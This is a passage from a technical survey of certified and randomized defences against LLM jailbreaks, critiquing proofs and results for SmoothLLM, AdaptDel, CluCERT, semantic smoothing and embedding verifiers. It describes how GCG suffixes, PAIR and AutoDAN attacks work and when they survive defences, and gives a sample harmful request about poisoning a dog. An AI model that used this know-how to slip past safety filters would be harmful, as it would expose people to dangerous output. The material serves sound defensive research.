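The limit K − 1 applies to the meaning of the prompts. It limits a filter's certified radius only if the filter agrees with the true meaning throughout the family, so that every prompt it flags really is harmful. For masking, the bound itself leads to the same limit. A filter that agrees with the meaning cannot flag a copy in which all K essential tokens are hidden, so p_A is at most 1 − β^K. Substituting this value into the masking bound gives

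p_adv ≥ β^d − β^K,

which is zero at d = K. In the example with β = 0.1 and p_A = 0.9995, such a filter would need a request with K of at least 4.

Real filters do not always satisfy this condition. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill in the masked words, the Llama-3-8B filter reached a mean radius of 2.76, above the estimated limit of 2.12. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from the surrounding words even when the essential ones are missing. If the estimates of K are right, at least one request has a certified radius of K or more, and its certificate guarantees that the system rejects at least one harmless prompt.

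The limit matters less for longer prompts. Repeating a request five times raises the average estimate of K − 1 to 14.6, because an attacker has to change every repetition. The highest mean radius, however, was 6.84. Chen and colleagues attribute most of this gap to random changes that treat all tokens as equally important. They leave open how to prove a bound when the changes depend on the text.

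### Changing only the user's text

In a chat system, the user writes only part of the prompt. The application adds a template of instructions and markers that the user cannot edit. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the family as the prompts an attacker can make by replacing up to r of the N tokens in the user's text, with the template unchanged. The defence never hides the template, because the model needs it to work properly.

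Cheng and colleagues' method, stratified ablation, keeps a random selection of k user tokens in their original positions and prevents the model from using the rest. They also train the model to recognise harmful requests from such fragments. The system takes a majority vote over many random selections.

The probability that a selection contains none of the r replaced tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

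In those cases the seed and the attacked prompt look the same to the model. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − ρ, the attacker may turn every vote from "harmful" to "safe". The winning label can lose 1 − ρ of the votes and the other label can gain as many, so the lead can shrink by 2(1 − ρ). The proof therefore requires a lead greater than 2 − 2ρ. But the theorem Cheng and colleagues state requires only a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ, and their certification procedure uses this weaker condition.

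The weaker condition is wrong. At the setting Cheng and colleagues recommend, the defence keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single token replaced by the attacker appears in 70% of the selections. If the model answers "safe" whenever that token is present, a unanimous vote for "harmful" becomes a 70% to 30% vote for "safe". The condition from the proof would require a lead of more than 1.4 at this setting. A lead cannot exceed 1, so the method certifies no replaced tokens. They report, however, a mean certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG.

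| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |

The reported mean does not follow from the weaker condition either. With 100,000 selections and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote establishes a lead of only about 0.99986. At the 70% setting, that lead allows at most seven replaced tokens. The accuracy reported at this setting on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is also inconsistent, at 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another. The threat model includes insertions and deletions, but the proof covers only replacements.

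The experimental results do not depend on the theorem. Cheng and colleagues found that GCG's attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2% with the defence at 70%. The fixed template is also a reasonable restriction where the application prevents users from changing it. But the certificate uses a majority vote, which also gave Chen and colleagues a radius of zero. Replacing the vote with a low threshold would allow larger radii, but it would also bring the false alarms and extra copies described above.

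### Counting tokens and measuring distance

A limit on the number of changed tokens treats every replacement as equally large. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) proposes a family that also accounts for the size of each change. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. The method selects a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, much as Cohen and colleagues did with pixels. Its certificate depends on how many tokens the attacker changes and how far the embeddings move.

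Measuring embedding distance allows finer distinctions than counting tokens. It also restricts the attacker to tokens with nearby embeddings, although a real attacker can type any token and has no reason to choose a nearby one. A distance limit small enough to exclude most of the vocabulary would exclude the unrelated tokens that GCG often picks. For suffixes, the method pads prompts to a fixed length with dummy tokens, so that added text replaces padding. The guarantee applies to suffixes that fit within that length.

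### Edit distance

Edit distance allows changes in length without padding. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A family of radius r contains every text within r edits of the original, so it includes everything in the replacement family of the same radius.

The random deletions of *AdaptDel* are enough to certify these families because two texts that are a few edits apart share a long sequence of tokens in the same order. If the deletions remove everything outside that common sequence, the two texts can leave identical remainders. The bound is simplest if the defence deletes every token with the same probability p. Let p_A now be the probability that the classifier gives the original label to a random remainder of the original text. After r edits of one kind, that probability is at least

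- p^r · p_A if the attacker inserts r tokens;
- p_A − (1 − p^r) if the attacker replaces r tokens;
- 1 − (1 − p_A) / p^r if the attacker deletes r tokens.

The bound for replacements is the masking bound with deletion in place of masking. The bound for insertions is stronger because, once the inserted tokens are deleted, the remaining text has the same distribution as it would for the original. With p = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 0.056 after four insertions and zero after four replacements.

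The main contribution of *AdaptDel* is a deletion rate that rises with the length of the text, since a long text usually stays recognisable after losing a larger share of its words. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. The certification procedure therefore checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements for each radius. As printed, the procedure returns the first radius that fails the check. It should return the previous radius, as described in the accompanying text and supported by the theorem.

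The tests used classifiers for sentiment, spam and unreliable news, not safety filters. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts in the certified family. In a text of a few hundred words, each further edit multiplies that number by several million, so the improvement corresponds to about four or five more edits. On Yelp reviews, the mean certified radius rose from 0.75 words with a fixed deletion rate to 0.99 with a variable rate. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 57%, compared with 69% for the same kind of model without random deletion.

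The proof doesn't require a majority vote, so a safety filter could use the same bounds with a low threshold. The limit set by meaning would be at least as strict as for replacements, because the edit family contains the replacement family, and it could be stricter, since inserting one word can make a request harmless. *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning. But an attacker who rewrites the whole request can keep its meaning while making far more edits than any of these radii allow.

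## Families defined by how fragile an attack is

Every family described so far contains prompts close to a seed prompt in tokens, words or embeddings. Researchers have also defined a family by behaviour, as the set of attacks that stop working once enough of their characters are changed. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee over such a family for a defence that changes characters at random.

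SmoothLLM started from the observation that GCG suffixes can stop working when a few of their characters are changed. The unmodified suffixes got harmful responses from Vicuna for 98% of the AdvBench requests and from Llama 2 for 51%. After random changes to a tenth of each suffix's characters, the attack success rate fell below 1% for at least one type of change.

### Perturbing copies and voting

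SmoothLLM makes N copies of the incoming prompt and changes a share q of the characters in each. It can replace scattered characters with random ones (a swap), replace a run of neighbouring characters (a patch) or insert extra characters. The defence has no information about whether the prompt contains a suffix or where it begins, so the changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, including the request. The model responds to every copy, and a judge labels each response as harmful or not. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful responses. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

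The vote is over the model's responses rather than a filter's labels, so the guarantee depends on the judge that decides which responses are jailbreaks. For GCG, Robey and colleagues used a judge that checks for stock refusal phrases. When they changed 20% of the characters in a prompt, Llama 2 often replied that the question made no sense, which counted as a jailbreak because the reply contained none of the phrases.

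### The guarantee for k-unstable suffixes

Suppose a suffix S makes the model comply with a harmful request. Robey and colleagues call S k-unstable if the attack fails whenever k or more characters of S are changed and still works whenever fewer are.

Suppose the whole prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the defence picks M of the m positions at random and swaps the characters there. The number X of picked positions that fall in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many red balls someone draws from an urn without putting any back:

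Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs, so their probabilities do not add up to 1. The later work described below has the correct count.

Let α be the probability that the model does not give a harmful response to a random copy. For a k-unstable suffix, α is the probability that at least k suffix characters change. This is slightly less than Pr[X ≥ k], because a random character occasionally matches the one it replaces. The copies are independent, so the vote is like N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α, and the defence succeeds if at least half the tosses are heads. The defence success probability is

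DSP = Σ (t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t).

A few votes bring the DSP close to 1 if α is well above one half, but further votes push it towards 0 if α is well below one half.

Robey and colleagues present k-instability as a simplifying assumption that their measurements support, and use the resulting guarantee to choose N and q. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates it under the same assumption.

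Taken literally, the assumption is very strong because it covers every string of the same length as S, including strings that have nothing in common with it. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of equal length that differ in k or more places, neither is k-unstable. The definition also keeps the request fixed, although the defence garbles the request too. The proof assumes that the garbling has no effect, but a model might fail to recognise a misspelled harmful request and answer it.

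### Allowing some attacks to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working at some number of changes. They generated attacks for 500 harmful requests, changed a growing number of characters and measured the attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off above zero. A curve of the form

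ASR(i) = a · e^(−b·i) + c

fitted the results well, where i is the number of changed characters. They explain the shape by supposing that an attack depends on a few critical characters. If each change has the same chance p of hitting one, the chance that i changes all miss is (1 − p)^i, which falls exponentially. The constant c is the share of attacks that succeed however many characters change.

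They therefore relax the definition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, among the random copies in which at least k of its characters have changed, no more than a share ε still produce a harmful response. Because this definition refers to the copies that the defence actually makes, it allows for changes to the request, and the existence of another working suffix no longer matters. The bound becomes

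α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k],

which treats every copy with fewer than k changes as a successful attack.

The original assumption is too optimistic about the defence, since it rules out survivors that Kumarappan and Mehrotra found in their experiments, although they describe it as overly conservative. Setting ε above zero lowers the guarantee.

An operator sets ε according to how much risk to accept, then takes the smallest k at which the fitted curve is no higher than ε. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with swapped characters, the fitted values are a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. With ε = 0.05, k must be at least 5.49, so the operator uses k = 6. If ε is below c, no value of k is large enough.

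### A worked example

Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. The defence changes 10% of the prompt, or 24 characters, so on average 10 of the changes fall in the suffix. The probability that at least six do is 0.978, and multiplying by 0.95 gives a bound of 0.929 for each copy.

With ten copies, the defence fails only if six or more produce harmful responses, which has a probability of about 2 in 100,000. The stated goal was a DSP of at least 95%, and two copies would already reach 99.5% because a tie counts in favour of the defence.

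The result depends heavily on k. The following bounds keep ε at 0.05 and everything else in the example the same.

| k | Probability of at least k picks in the suffix | Bound for one copy | Bound for ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.99998 |
| 8 | 0.863 | 0.820 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 0.553 | 0.745 |
| 12 | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.069 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 30 the bound is zero because the defence makes only 24 changes per copy, so no copy can have 30. Adding votes does not raise the bound. The attack may still fail, but the proof gives no reason to expect that. Both versions of the theorem exclude this case by requiring k to be at most M.

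The published measurements can lead to a k this large. Still using GCG on Llama 2, Kumarappan and Mehrotra changed a run of neighbouring characters instead of scattered ones, and the attack's success rate fell more slowly, with a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043. On that curve, ε = 0.05 requires k = 28, again more than 24. Accepting ε = 0.10 would reduce k to 10.

The operator could also change more of the prompt. To change an average of 30 characters in the suffix, the defence would have to alter 72 characters overall, or 30% of the text. Much lower rates already reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts. When Robey and colleagues used 20 copies of each prompt and altered a patch covering 5% of each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

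### Averages and single attacks

The definition applies to one suffix at a time, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from an average over hundreds of attacks. The difference matters because voting helps only when each copy of the same attack has a good chance of failing.

Suppose 5% of the suffixes survive almost any change, while the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average success rate after six changes is 5%, so the procedure gives ε = 0.05 and a DSP of 99.998%. When a suffix survives, however, all ten copies produce harmful responses and the attack wins the vote. Across the whole collection, the defence would succeed about 95% of the time, not 99.998%. The published curves cannot distinguish this situation from one in which every suffix survives 5% of the time.

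The average also seems to include attacks that never worked. With no characters changed, the fitted curve for swaps gives a success rate of only 31%. If the other 69% of the suffixes failed from the start and kept failing, the success rate among the working ones after six changes would be about 14% rather than 4%. This correction alone matters little, since ε = 0.14 still gives 0.84 per copy and 99.8% for ten votes. Attacks that differ widely in fragility are a bigger problem.

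The certificate also has no stated confidence level. Kumarappan and Mehrotra calculate confidence intervals for their measured success rates, but they choose k from the fitted curve without adding a margin for error.

### Which attacks belong to the family

Anyone can check whether a prompt is within three token replacements of a seed by comparing the two texts. Checking whether an attack is k-unstable requires running the model on altered versions of it, and knowing which part is the suffix. The answer can differ from one model to the next. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, ran SmoothLLM against GCG on three models:

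| Model | Attack success rate without defence | With SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 12.0% |

The defence removed less than half of the successful attacks on Qwen2.5, the most recent of the three models. A value of ε fitted on Llama 2 would have been far too low for Qwen2.5.

Fragility also depends on the type of attack. In the PAIR attack, one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate falls more slowly than GCG's as more characters are changed, and levels off higher. They attribute this to PAIR's reliance on the prompt's meaning, which a few typing errors rarely destroy. They respond by raising k or accepting a larger ε, but the guarantee is empty once k exceeds the number of changes the defence makes. Like the certificate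 for erase-and-check, the guarantee does not cover fluent jailbreaks in general, and Pratap and colleagues found no consistent protection against them in practice.

An operator could avoid k and ε by estimating α directly from the votes on an incoming prompt. If the model refuses all ten copies, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives a lower limit of 0.69 for α at 95% confidence. Pratap and colleagues calculate that a unanimous vote needs at least six copies for this limit to exceed one half. But the result applies only to that prompt, not to other attacks.

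Attackers can also try to leave the family by finding suffixes that survive random changes. GCG's ordinary search does not reward this, so its suffixes may be fragile more because of how it searches than because of any limit on what a suffix can do. Robey and colleagues reply that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly. GCG uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, and SmoothLLM's random edits and vote provide none. They built a substitute that alters tokens instead of characters, ran GCG against it and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

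That result is evidence about only one way of searching for an attack. An attack that needs no gradients can run against the complete defence. Lin and colleagues ran PAIR this way, and its success rate against SmoothLLM rose from 52% to 60% on Vicuna and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues call for research into attacks that low-compute random changes cannot stop, and suggest adding meaningful text or using randomness in the search.

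Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence's random changes. They advise operators to refit the curve for each combination of model, attack and type of change, and warn that the exponential pattern may not hold for other combinations. They also acknowledge that they tested only 7-billion-parameter models. Within these limits, the procedure can help an operator decide how many copies to make against a known type of attack. For an unfamiliar attack, the operator has no data from which to fit ε. The radius certificates that Chen and colleagues computed for the same random character changes need no such data.

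### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

Lin and colleagues offer what they describe as a general analysis of defences that perturb copies of a prompt and take a vote. Their own defence, disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, changes random characters or words in each copy, then rewrites it as normal text, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing it or summarising it. The model responds to the rewritten copies, and the system refuses if most of the responses are refusals.

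Their theorem starts from α(q), the probability that the model refuses one copy when the defence disrupts a share q of the prompt. To guarantee a DSP of at least 1 − δ with N copies, it is enough that

α(q) ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to fall below its expected value. For ten copies and a DSP of 95%, the condition requires α to be at least 0.887. The exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight.

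The theorem assumes that the model already refuses most of the altered copies, which k-instability was meant to establish, so it can be stated without k, a suffix or any particular attack. The family now consists of all attacks for which α(q) is high enough, and membership still depends on how the model responds to each attack.

To connect α with the amount of disruption, Lin and colleagues add a second assumption, α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it would show that the refusal rate rises by at most Lq, while the argument requires a rise of at least Lq. The inequality is therefore a separate assumption about fragility, with L in the role that k had before. If the model refuses none of the unaltered copies and the defence disrupts 10% of the text, L must be at least 8.9 for ten copies to reach 95%. For an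 attack that survives every disruption, L is zero and no value of q is enough. Lin and colleagues do not estimate L for any attack or model.

They use k again to explain why rewriting should help. If an attack fails after k changes and rewriting contributes Δ of them, the random step has to make only k − Δ. This assumes that a change made by a paraphrase does as much damage as a random character, although the paraphrase is meant to restore readable text. Their own plot of prompt embeddings gives little support to the idea that more change means a better defence, since the prompts that the defence stopped had moved less than the ones that got through.

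The experiments are more convincing than the theory. When a small trained network chose the rewriting operation, GCG's success rate fell to 0% on Vicuna and Llama 2 and to 1% on Qwen2.5. Without the rewriting step, GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5 was still 10.3%. With the defence, Vicuna scored 36.7% on a standard test of instruction following, close to its 38.1% with no defence. SmoothLLM reduced the score to 19.8%.

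The rewriting operations come from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all four from SmoothLLM. Ji, Hou and colleagues write that early defences had shown promise against attacks built from odd tokens, but that none resisted semantic attacks without too great a loss of ordinary performance. Their defence replaces random typing errors with rewordings meant to keep the prompt's meaning.

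## Families of rewordings that keep the meaning

A person who wants a harmful answer can ask for it in words very different from the seed prompt's. The natural family for this threat is every prompt with the same request as the seed, however many tokens differ. Nobody has a formula for "the same request", so researchers use a substitute that a computer can check or generate: a list of synonyms, a region of an embedding space, the output of a paraphrasing model, or a minimum similarity score. Any proof then covers only the substitute, which may match the intended family well or badly.

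### Synonym lists

The simplest family lets an attacker swap any number of words in a text, each for an entry on a fixed list of substitutes. Jia and colleagues certified text classifiers against such swaps in 2019, as Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe in *NLP Verification*. If a 20-word text has four substitutes for each word, the family has 5^20 members, or about 95 trillion.

The proof uses interval bound propagation. The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the text, the method finds the lowest and highest value the original word and its substitutes take in each coordinate. It then computes, layer by layer, the range of values each number inside the network could reach. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, every combination of substitutes gets the correct label.

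The calculation is fast, but the ranges widen at each layer. Casadio and colleagues note that the calculation cannot certify anything useful for networks with more than about ten layers. The methods they list as giving certainty were applied to networks of up to about a million parameters, while randomized smoothing has been applied to networks of up to about a billion.

Anyone can check whether a prompt belongs to a synonym family by looking at the list of substitutes, but the list doesn't account for context. "Shoot" can mean "photograph", so a list with that substitute turns "how do I shoot my neighbour" into a question about photography. Jia and colleagues found a milder case, in which changing "good" to "best" can alter whether one sentence follows from another. As with token replacements, harmless prompts in the family limit how much of it a certificate should cover.

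### CluCERT

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses synonyms in its defence, but its family of rewordings includes any text an attacker can make by replacing up to d words with any others. The paper starts with a review that praises an airline's "thoughtful" response to delays. Changing "thoughtful" to "polite" shifts a model's verdict from positive to mixed. The paper presents this as a likely error, though a reader could defend the mixed verdict, since "polite" is fainter praise.

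The defence first uses a language model to rank the words by importance and drops the least important ones. It then makes many copies of the remaining n words. In each copy, it keeps s randomly chosen words and replaces the others with synonyms, mainly from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It discards copies that are too dissimilar from the original and clusters the rest by their embeddings. Only the copies in the largest cluster vote on the label.

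Let p_c(w) be the probability that a random copy of text w gets label c, and let w′ differ from w in at most d words. The bound is

|p_c(w) − p_c(w′)| ≤ γ · Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

Δ is the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word, and γ is an upper bound on how often the label changes in those cases. The method certifies d changes if the winning label leads by more than 2γΔ.

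The proof is in the longer preprint, *CluCERT* (2025), which defines γ as a worst case over all pairs of texts. The proof assumes that the choice of kept words fully determines a copy, so γ is 1 if any pair gets different labels. In practice, the method sets γ to p_c(w), which assumes that the classifier's vote is independent of whether the changed words are kept. That assumption is unsafe because an attacker would change the words that the classifier relies on.

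Suppose a text has ten words and each copy keeps three, so Δ is 0.3 for one changed word. There are two labels, and the classifier picks the right one on every copy that keeps one key word and on 70% of the other copies. It is then right on 79% of all copies, so the right label leads by 0.58. With γ = 1 the required lead is 0.6, so the method can't certify the text against one changed word. With γ = 0.79 the required lead is 0.474, so it can. But an attacker who replaces the key word can change the classifier's answer on every copy that includes the replacement, and the right label then loses with 49% of the votes.

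The other steps also cause problems. The proof requires w and w′ to produce identical copies when none of the changed words is kept. But dictionary synonyms depend on the word being replaced, so if the attacker changed "dog" to "car", the replacements are synonyms for "car". Clustering can also magnify a small change. If 51% of the copies form one group that votes "harmful" and the other 49% form a second that votes "safe", the filtered vote is unanimously "harmful". Moving 2% of the copies to the second group makes it unanimously "safe". Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text, but changing one word in the original could alter which words the ranking keeps.

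With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, Wang and colleagues report mean certified radii of 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for arithmetic problems. Without clustering, the radii were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05. Using a dictionary instead of a language model to fill the gaps made the method about 6.8 times faster than an earlier one. The abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the published experiments cover only these three tasks and two attacks on text classifiers, so they give no certified radius for refusals.

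### Regions around a sentence

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole sentence. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings have embeddings close together. Casadio and colleagues certify small classifiers that take 30-number embeddings as input. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions so that a system can avoid answering them, which is close to what a safety filter does.

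The simplest region is a cube that extends a distance ε from the sentence's embedding in every coordinate. Casadio and colleagues compare it with a box fitted to rewordings. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", they make six altered versions, for example by dropping "me", swapping two words or changing "are" to "were". They embed all seven sentences and take the lowest and highest value in each coordinate as the sides of the box. Rotating the axes beforehand to follow the spread of the points makes the box fit more tightly. The tightest convex shape around the points would be better, but finding it in 30 dimensions takes too much computation.

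A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every point in the region. Casadio and colleagues used four verifiers, and the figures below come from two, ERAN and Marabou. ERAN computes approximate ranges, so it can fail to prove something true, while Marabou decides each case exactly. To see whether the regions contain real rewordings, they also generated 144,500 altered questions about machines and 11,209 altered medical questions, and counted how many fell inside.

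| Task and region | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | not given | 1.95% |
| Machine: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Machine: boxes around word edits | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Machine: one box around all questions | 0% | not given | 50.9% |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.9% | not given | 0.09% |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
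| Medical: boxes around rewritten sentences | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| Medical: one box around all questions | 0% | not given | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain very few rewordings. For medical questions, they contained 10 of the 11,209. A cube contains infinitely many points, most of which are not the embedding of any sentence, and nobody can invert the embedding to find which sentences a region contains. Larger regions contain more rewordings but are more likely to include a point the classifier gets wrong.

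Fitting the region to rewordings improves the trade-off. For questions about machines, the boxes have nearly the same average volume as the larger cubes, but Marabou verified over six times as many boxes, and the boxes contained more rewordings. However, the last column counts every sentence that falls in any region, verified or not. For example, the single box around all questions contains half the rewordings but was not verified. The share of rewordings with a guarantee could therefore be much lower than 47.7%. The test rewordings also came from the same kinds of edit as those used to draw the boxes.

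A region can also contain sentences that don't keep the original meaning. When asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the user is talking to a machine. If this sentence's embedding lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and propose reporting its frequency alongside the other two measures.

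### Paraphrases written by a model

An evaluator can define the family as a language model's paraphrases of the seed instead of drawing a region. If the family is a fixed list of five paraphrases and the system is deterministic, testing all five proves how the system behaves on those five only. If the family is everything the model could write, it contains almost any text, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token some probability. Bounding the chance of failure on a randomly drawn paraphrase avoids both problems but gives no worst-case guarantee.

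Semantic smoothing uses paraphrases as part of the defence. Ji and colleagues make several copies of the incoming prompt and rewrite each with one of seven operations: correcting the spelling, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting. As in SmoothLLM, a majority vote over the model's responses decides whether the system refuses. A small trained network can choose the operations for each prompt.

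Ji and colleagues prove no bound for this procedure. Let p_A be the probability that the model refuses a random rewriting of the seed. For an attacked prompt, that probability is at least p_A − D, where D measures how much the two prompts' possible rewritings differ. D is 0 if both prompts lead to the same rewritings with the same probabilities, and 1 if they have no rewritings in common. For random masking, D is at most 1 − β^d. For a paraphrasing model, a proof would need a bound on D for every prompt in the family, including prompts written to influence the paraphraser. The proof could not assume that the paraphraser treats all prompts with the same meaning alike, because that is the robustness the certificate is meant to establish.

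The experimental results also suggest that the protection does not come from keeping the meaning. Ji and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B on 50 AdvBench requests with two adaptive attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of ordinary prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the system's response to an older model's.

| Defence | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Preferred responses |
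|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% | 86.9% |
| Spelling correction | 68% | 84% | 81.9% |
| Paraphrase | 64% | 66% | 76.0% |
| Summary | 38% | 46% | 63.1% |
| Operations chosen by the trained network | 34% | 42% | 84.4% |

Paraphrasing stopped few of PAIR's attacks, while summarising stopped half. This makes sense for semantic attacks, such as a request set in a fictional world where fraud is legal. A faithful paraphrase keeps that setting, but a summary may drop it. Summaries also drop details from ordinary prompts, which probably explains the loss in quality. The trained network mostly avoided that loss by using summaries and reformatting for attacks, and lighter edits for ordinary prompts.

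It is unclear what meaning a paraphrase of GCG's nonsense suffixes should keep. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts. In 83 cases, it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone or a particular output format. In the other 17, it left the suffix out.

### Measured differences between paraphrases

Without a proof, an evaluator can still measure how often a system treats close paraphrases differently. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) does this with ParaGuard, a collection that starts from 2,000 prompts that look risky but are meant to be safe and adds up to five paraphrases of each. A paraphrase had to score at least 0.60 for similarity to the original, differ enough from it in its characters, and fall in the middle range of an automatic risk score.

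Llama 2 13B refused 62% of the 10,724 prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7%, GPT-4o-mini 3.8% and o3 8.1%. Anonto and colleagues then compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored each comparison by combining the differences in token embeddings, in predicted token probabilities and in how predictable each prompt was for the model. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often, but 41% of Mistral 7B's refusals scored at least 0.75, compared with 0.4% of Qwen 3 8B's.

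They interpret a high score as a contradictory refusal. But the score rises as the two prompts become less alike, so a high score can also mean that the model had accepted no prompt very close to the refused one. The accepted prompts also need not be paraphrases of the refused one. The results therefore don't show how many groups of paraphrases contain both accepted and refused prompts, the figure most relevant to a certificate.

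Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open filters that check a model's response after it is written. They reworded safe and unsafe responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection about hate speech. For each filter, they counted how many responses had at least one paraphrase that the filter labeled differently from the original.

Rewording changed the filter's label for less than 1% of responses it had confidently labelled safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently labelled unsafe, depending on the filter. The higher rates matter more for security because they mean that rewording can get an unsafe response past the filter. Their exact values are uncertain because the groups of unsafe responses seem to have been small. A rate of 35.71%, for example, would result from 5 changes among 14 responses.

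Pinneri and Louizos also trained the filters to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. The average rate of changed labels fell for every filter, including from 28% to 9% for the larger version of Granite Guardian. Training towards the average score of each group of paraphrases often gave the most consistent filters, but partly because it pushed scores upwards, so that the filters labelled more responses safe, which does not in itself make them more accurate. A different target, which took account of the spread of scores, reduced the changes while raising accuracy in most cases.

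Neither study measures how often a model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request also refuses close paraphrases of it. ParaGuard contains only prompts meant to be harmless, and Pinneri and Louizos reworded responses rather than requests.

### Chains of small rewordings

A similarity threshold such as ParaGuard's 0.60 is usually a limit on cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The same formula works on word counts, where it is easy to check by hand. If two sentences have ten different words each, their cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by ten, so a threshold of 0.9 requires them to share at least nine words.

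| Step | Request | Similarity to previous step | Similarity to seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tell me how to quietly poison the dog next door | | 1.0 |
| 1 | Tell me how to quietly drug the dog next door | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Tell me how to quietly sedate the dog next door | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Tell me how to quietly calm the dog next door | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Tell me how to gently calm the dog next door | 0.9 | 0.8 |

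Each step replaces a word with a near-synonym and meets the threshold, but the last request is harmless. Comparing every version with the seed instead of the previous version excludes step 4 but still admits step 3, which is already harmless. "What is a discreet method for poisoning my neighbour's dog?" rewords the original request but scores 0.1.

With sentence embeddings, that last paraphrase would be easier to detect, but chains of rewordings can still drift. If each sentence has a similarity of at least θ to the one before, the similarity between the first and last sentences can fall to cos(k · arccos θ) after k steps, as long as the total angle stays below 180 degrees. With θ = 0.60, it can fall to −0.28 in two steps. Even with θ = 0.95, five steps can turn the embedding by more than 90 degrees. Whether real sentences exist along such a path depends on the embedding model.

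If prompt A makes the same request as B, and B the same as C, then A should make the same request as C. A system that could recognise this relation perfectly would be easy to certify, because it could replace each prompt with one standard wording and check only that. Matches based on synonym lists or similarity thresholds don't carry over in this way. If the family includes everything that a chain of such matches can reach, it will contain harmless requests. If it stops at a fixed distance from the seed prompt, the designer has to choose the distance.

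### Who decides what is equivalent

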